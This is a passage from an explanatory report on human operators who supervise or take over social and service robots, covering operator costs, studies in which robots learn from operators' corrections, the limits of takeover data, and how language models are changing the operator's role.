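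Such jobs can disappear quickly. At the original ratio, the 20 robots in Seoul would need seven to ten operators at a time, but they now need one. Few people can have lost their jobs, because the service started with only four robots, but it grew to 20 without needing more operators on duty. The head of the company's robotics laboratory says the company has "gradually transferred decisions once made by people to the system".

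Operators in Seoul used to watch every robot continuously, but now the system gives them specific tasks when a robot needs help. This probably makes the job less monotonous, but an operator may also go from one difficult situation to the next all day, without the easy stretches in between.

Operators of conversational robots should be harder to replace at this rate, because visitors won't wait as long for an answer as a robot can wait at a kerb. But a company that uses hybrid control to save labour has the same incentive to rely less on its operators each year. The café in Tokyo is different because its purpose is to employ disabled people.

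Critics also worry that companies will move the work to wherever wages are lowest. If a person in Canada can operate a robot in Japan, so can a person in a much poorer country. Work that involves conversation is harder to move, because the operator has to speak the visitors' language fluently and know something about the place. Neither matters much for freeing a delivery robot from a kerb. A relocated job might pay well by local standards and still offer less protection than the same job in the country where the robot is. The published figures from Seoul don't include operators' wages or where they work, so it's unclear from them whether this criticism applies there.

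### What an hour of a robot's time costs

Baba and colleagues do report a wage. They paid their workers 1,100 yen an hour in the autumn of 2020, slightly above Tokyo's legal minimum of 1,013 yen, plus 100 yen for each person who scanned the code. The basic labour cost is:

*labour cost per robot-hour* = *hourly wage* ÷ *robots per operator*

With one robot per operator, this comes to 1,100 yen per robot-hour. That includes idle time, because the workers earned the hourly wage whether or not anyone stopped. If operators had a five-minute paid break every hour, as the pilots did at the café in 2018, and someone had to cover for them, the cost would rise to 1,200 yen. The bonus, the employment agency's fee, training and the robot itself would add to that.

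The workers earned the same wage for standing beside the poster. A teleoperated robot with its own operator therefore saves no labour, and it may cost more per scan if the lower scanning rate is real. An employer would need another reason to use one, such as hiring people who can't travel.

The robots become cheaper because they share an operator. At the same wage, an operator shared by two robots, as at the aquarium, would cost 550 yen per robot-hour. Sharing one among 20, as in Seoul, would cut this to 55 yen, but visitors to 20 talking robots would wait far too long unless each robot very rarely needed help.

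A robot that costs little per hour can still be an expensive service if few people use it. At the station, each additional visitor whom the robot guided correctly took about 22 minutes of the operator's total time. At 1,100 yen an hour, that is about 400 yen in wages per additional visitor. This is a rough estimate because the wage figure and the trial are more than a decade apart. If the same operator could look after two robots and each still guided as many visitors correctly, the cost would fall to about 200 yen.

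## Using takeovers to train the robot

Operators would cost less if the software could learn from each problem they handled. A takeover produces a labelled example that records the situation, what the robot was about to do, and what the operator did instead. Suppose a visitor at the train station asks for Kyoto in words the speech recogniser doesn't cover. The software is about to repeat its offer of directions, but the operator picks the Kyoto directions from the menu. With enough of these examples, developers could train the software to pick the directions itself.

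Kanda and colleagues did something similar with their shopping mall robot. But Miniota and colleagues point out that researchers often throw away the data from hidden operators when a study ends.

### Learning while the operator works

Some researchers had already recorded hidden operators and trained software on the recordings afterwards. Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2015) proposed in *SPARC* (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies) that the software should learn during the session instead. They had in mind therapy for autistic children, in which a therapist often has to control the robot throughout. The software would suggest actions, and the therapist would only have to correct the bad ones.

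They tested the idea on ten people from a robotics research group. Each person supervised a small humanoid robot that was helping a "child" sort pictures into happy and sad. A second robot played the child, so that every supervisor dealt with the same model of behaviour. The supervised robot could prompt the child, praise it, comment on a mistake or wait. It displayed its choice on a screen and carried it out after three seconds unless the supervisor chose something else. After each decision, the software retrained a small neural network on all the decisions so far.

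Everyone spent ten minutes with this robot and ten with one that chose its actions at random. Some people had the learning robot first, and the others had it second.

| Share of actions that supervisors overrode | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Learning robot | 31% | 46% |
| Random robot | 50% | 68% |

In each session, supervisors overrode the learning robot about 20 percentage points less often than the random robot. Those who started with the random robot overrode it only slightly more often than the learning robot they had next (50% against 46%), but supervisors overrode both robots more in the second session, perhaps because they had worked out a strategy by then. Comparing the robots within the same session is therefore fairer. The "child" did about equally well with both.

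A robot that acts at random is easy to beat, so the experiment shows only that the software learned something useful. Supervisors still had to watch every suggestion, and Senft and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces interventions but not the attention the job requires. The operator has less to do but still can't look after another robot.

In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) compared the method with interactive reinforcement learning, in which a person teaches mainly by rewarding the robot's actions. Their method was safer and faster, and it didn't give the teacher a high workload. But neither experiment involved a robot learning to deal with people.

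### Teaching a robot to help children

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) used the method in two primary schools in Plymouth, England. Seventy-five children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they kept animals alive by moving them to the right food. A small humanoid robot across the screen from them could give hints, encouragement and reminders of the rules, with 655 possible actions in all. The software described each moment of the game with 210 numbers, such as an animal's energy or the time since the child last touched something.

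The researchers compared three versions of the robot, each with 25 children. The passive robot explained the game and then gave no help. The supervised robot learned from a teacher who sat out of the child's view with a tablet. The autonomous robot used what the software had learned from the 25 supervised sessions, and nobody corrected it. The teacher was a psychology PhD student who didn't know how the software learned or what the researchers expected to find, though she later became a co-author.

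The supervised robot learned in four steps:

1. Twice a second, the software compared the state of the game with its stored examples and looked for an action that the teacher had approved of in a similar state.
2. If it found a good enough match, it showed the action on the teacher's tablet.
3. The teacher could accept the suggestion, refuse it or choose another action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out the suggestion after a short delay.
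4. The software stored the action, the relevant part of the game's state, and a reward, which was positive for an action she accepted or chose and negative for one she refused.

When the teacher chose an action herself, she also marked what it depended on, such as the mouse and the wheat. The software could then ignore most of the 210 numbers, which let it learn from few examples. But if she replaced a suggestion with another action, the software learned only from her choice, not from the rejected suggestion.

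In the published record of one minute with the 23rd child, near the end of training, the teacher was still correcting most of the software's suggestions. Of eight suggestions, she accepted two, replaced two and answered four by telling the robot to wait. In one case, she stopped the robot from congratulating the child and then did so herself a second and a half later, after the child had fed another animal. The suggestion may have been right but slightly early, and a simple refusal doesn't convey that.

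### What the robot learned, and what it cost the teacher

The autonomous robot used only actions that the teacher had used. Its timing, measured from the last time the child had fed an animal, was similar to hers, but it used several actions more often or less often than she did. Senft and colleagues suggest that the software relied on some stored examples far more than others.

Children with the supervised or the autonomous robot found more correct pairs of animals and food than those with the passive one. Senft (2018) puts the improvement at 10% to 30% in the doctoral thesis *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*. But the children didn't learn more. In tests, those with the passive robot gained on average 12% of the knowledge they had lacked at the start, compared with 11% for the supervised robot and 14% for the autonomous one. The software had learned to help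 about as well as the teacher, whose help hadn't improved test results either.

The researchers expected the teacher's work to decrease as the software improved, but it didn't. The numbers of suggestions she accepted, suggestions she refused and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last.

Her diary gives a different impression. In the third session, she wrote that she was dismissing suggestions "more than I actually want to", and from about the twelfth she let the robot carry out many of them. She later said that controlling it had become really easy, although she still tended to block valid suggestions. Senft and colleagues think the main problem was that the software made suggestions too often, so she didn't always have time to judge them. Some of her refusals therefore taught the software to avoid actions that would have been fine.

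The method saved labour only once the teacher stopped supervising altogether. Training took a little over three hours, and the robot then helped 25 more children without her. If three hours of training could cut the station operator's load from 25% to 10%, it would save nine minutes per hour of service, and the time saved would equal the training time after 20 hours. This assumes the operator has other work to do in those nine minutes. A station robot would also probably need much longer training, because visitors can say anything.

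The school study didn't compare the taught robot with one that followed hand-written rules, which might have done just as well. A later project made that comparison. Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, point out that experts such as healthcare workers have usually only helped choose a robot's uses and main requirements. They instead had a fitness instructor train a robot coach during real exercise sessions. *Couch to 5km robot coach*, by Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues, describes the programme, which has three sessions a week for nine weeks and builds up to a full 30 minutes.

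*LEADOR* (2021), a guide to designing social robots with the people who will use them, reports that the taught coach behaved better than one with rules based on expert advice. The researchers also changed the cool-down phase during the teaching period. The instructor taught the robot to deal with the change, and it later did so by itself. With hand-written rules, a programmer would have had to update them.

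### Why takeovers can teach the wrong lesson

The teacher in the school study approved or corrected suggestions throughout each session. Under hybrid control, an operator steps in only occasionally, so takeovers are a less complete record of how the robot should behave.

Operators also respond to things that the robot's sensors don't record. Suppose that many visitors say nothing after the robot greets them. In 60% of these cases, the operator sees that the visitor is reading the timetable and waits. In the other 40%, the visitor looks lost and the operator offers help. If the software records only the silence, all the cases look identical to it. The best it can do is to wait every time, which will be wrong 40% of the time however many examples it has. For situations that look the same to the software:

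*lowest possible error rate* = 1 − *share of cases in which the operator made the most common choice*

Researchers can reduce this error with a better sensor, but not with more takeovers. They can also restrict operators to what the robot senses, so that the software has all the information operators base their decisions on. Miniota and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a robot tutor this way. But operators answer much more slowly when they have only a transcript, so restricting them may produce better training data but worse service.

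Takeovers also cover only the problems that someone noticed. The station operator didn't follow conversations until the software alerted them, so the software couldn't learn from takeovers there about visitors who got wrong directions and left without complaining. Developers may count those conversations as successes because the operator didn't step in. Senft's method has a similar weakness, since it treats a suggestion as acceptable if the teacher does nothing. That is reasonable when the teacher is watching one robot, but an operator with five may do nothing because they are looking at another screen.

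One remedy is to have someone review a random sample of the conversations in which nobody took over. This takes time, but the reviewer can do it when no visitors are waiting. It also requires keeping recordings of ordinary visitors, so a notice about the operator would also have to mention training.

What an operator says to one user may not suit another. If a user falls silent after mentioning an old dog, the operator might ask what the dog was called. The software should learn from this to ask about the last thing the user cared about, but it could just as easily learn to ask people about dogs. Choices from a menu avoid this problem because each one already stands for a general kind of response. The school robot's fixed set of 655 actions had the same advantage. Operators who speak freely give better answers, but someone has to work out what each answer was meant to do before the software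 can reuse it.

A rescue line may also work because of the operator's voice. "Really? What happened then?" can revive a conversation when a person says it with interest but fail in a synthetic voice. Developers should test learned lines in the robot's own voice before assuming that the words made them work.

*LEADOR* describes another distortion, which arises when teachers know they are teaching the robot. The teacher in the school study noticed that the robot rarely started certain actions, so she used them more often towards the end to make sure it would learn them. This was good teaching, but the examples no longer showed how often she thought a child needed those actions.

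### Collecting corrections from twelve robots

One robot may take months to produce enough takeovers to learn from, so it makes sense to pool takeovers from several robots. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots and collect corrections from all of them. The robots do laboratory tasks and don't talk to anyone. They put a beaker in a refrigerator, load a plate into a measuring instrument, move test tubes between racks, and place a beaker on a magnetic stirrer.

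One of the two people, the floor operator, walks among the robots, presses a key when one needs a takeover, and puts the objects back after each attempt. The other, the teleoperator, stays in one place and uses virtual reality equipment to control whichever robot needs help. Learning to teleoperate well can take weeks or months, so the researchers didn't want the teleoperator to spend time walking around or tidying up.

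Each takeover provides two kinds of training data. The teleoperator's movements show the robot how to recover from a mistake. The moment when the floor operator pressed the key becomes an example for a second model, which learns to predict when a robot needs help. This model is also given moments from normal operation, so a failure the floor operator missed could be labelled as normal.

After one or two rounds of training, the robots succeeded in 80% to 95% of attempts and completed 1.7 to 4.2 times as many tasks per hour as before. In the three tasks that had two rounds, the first round made the robots more successful but slower, because they had learned to recover from mistakes rather than avoid them. In the refrigerator task, successful attempts rose from 10 an hour to 19 after the first round and 42 after the second.

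The second round worked better partly because the improved robots produced more good attempts of their own to learn from. Another model cut the parts of each attempt in which a robot was idle or heading for a mistake, and kept the parts in which it made progress or recovered. Training on these edited recordings along with the human corrections raised the success rate 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the same number of corrections alone.

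A talking robot could have the same problem as the robots after their first round. If it learns only from takeovers, it may become good at apologising and changing the subject, but not at keeping the user from getting bored. Developers should therefore also train it on conversations that went well without help.

Other parts of the system would be harder to copy. It is much harder to tell whether a user felt understood than whether a beaker is in the refrigerator. The floor operator can also put the beaker back and let the robot try again, but a visitor who has had a bad conversation won't start over. The division of labour might transfer more easily, since station staff could press a button when they see a confused visitor and leave the talking to a remote operator.

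### What language models have changed

In most of the experiments with operators, the robots chose from fixed phrases, so often only an operator could give an answer that nobody had written in advance. A large language model can produce such an answer without an operator. The software in the 2024 listening experiment, in which a few seconds of an operator's speech raised empathy ratings, did not include a large language model.

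In their review of robots with language models, Wang and colleagues found that researchers still kept a human involved to handle conversational breakdowns, inappropriate replies, physical safety risks and implicit cues that the robot missed. At the station, the main problem was instead that the speech recogniser misunderstood most of what visitors said.

Inappropriate replies can make more work for operators. A robot with fixed phrases will bore people, but it will say only what its designers have read. Designers can't read all of a language model's replies in advance, and a fluent but unsuitable reply doesn't trigger an alarm the way silence does. Wang and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who approves each generated reply before the robot speaks it. The experimenter has to pay attention to every reply, even if almost all of them are fine.

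The review also describes language models that failed to understand humour or to reason about space and quantities, and robots that couldn't tell whether people were talking to them or to each other. This list is better evidence of researchers' concerns than of current robots' limits, and it doesn't show how common such failures are now. The search for studies took place in July 2025, so the models covered are well over a year old, and current ones are much more capable.

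Some researchers have already replaced their operators. Wang and colleagues describe a three-year study of a robot for people with dementia that moved from a hidden operator to a GPT language model. They also cite a system in which ChatGPT generates the feedback that trains a robot to suit its user, with very little human effort. This could save a company much of the cost of a human teacher, but the robot would learn what counts as good help from the model's feedback instead of from an experienced operator.

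Language models may also make takeovers easier to reuse. Developers could store past takeovers, find the ones most like the present conversation, and give them to the model as examples before it replies. The school robot also looked up similar moments in the game, but a language model can adapt the operator's words to a new topic. It could still generalize wrongly from an unusual case.

### Three weeks with a talking coffee robot

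Pineda and colleagues tested RoboCafé, a coffee robot with language models, in public. It was open from 11 am to 6 pm on weekdays for three weeks. The researchers excluded three of the 15 days because they had made setup errors, such as leaving the ordering screen off. On the other 12 days, 108 customers placed 148 orders, and the robot made 164 coffees.

Pineda and colleagues don't describe an operator who could speak for the robot, and they don't say whether staff stood by during opening hours. The robot's arm stopped automatically when a camera detected a hand in its workspace, and there was an emergency stop button. The trial therefore shows that the conversation could run without an operator, but not how much human work the service needed.

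The robot answered at least one remark in 75% of orders. In a third of orders, people kept talking to it after their coffee was ready. It used GPT-4o-mini for most replies and a small Llama model to sort remarks by topic. Both models were released in 2024, so a robot built now could use much better ones.

But the researchers emphasise failures that better language wouldn't have fixed. The robot recognised only 16 of 40 return visits, because it identified customers by the email address they typed, and many entered a new or misspelt one. It greeted its most frequent customer as a stranger every time, because this person entered different gibberish with each order. When five members of one group ordered within 16 minutes, it started a new conversation with each, even though one of them had stood beside three of the others as they ordered.

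Someone watching would have recognised the regular customer by the second or third day and seen that the group belonged together. The software couldn't have learned to do this from that person's corrections alone, because the researchers had chosen not to store facial features, for privacy reasons, and so it had nothing to connect one visit with the next. The problem is the same as with the silent visitors at the station, except that here the researchers had a good reason to leave the information out.

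After the trial, the researchers also had to watch video to work out who the customers were, who was with them and where each conversation ended, because the robot's logs didn't record this reliably. A company that wanted to improve such a robot might save money on an operator but spend some of it on people to watch recordings.

The RoboCafé researchers didn't test a version with an operator, so their results can't show what one would have added. Wang and colleagues also don't report comparing the same language-model robot with and without an operator. Researchers could test what an operator adds by repeating the listening experiment with a current model.

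An easier first test would use records of old takeovers. Researchers could give a current model the conversation up to the point where an operator stepped in, have it write the next line, and ask judges to compare that line with the operator's without knowing which is which. If the judges rarely preferred the operator's line, the model could probably have handled many of those moments. But the judges would see only the text, and couldn't tell whether the user would have kept talking.
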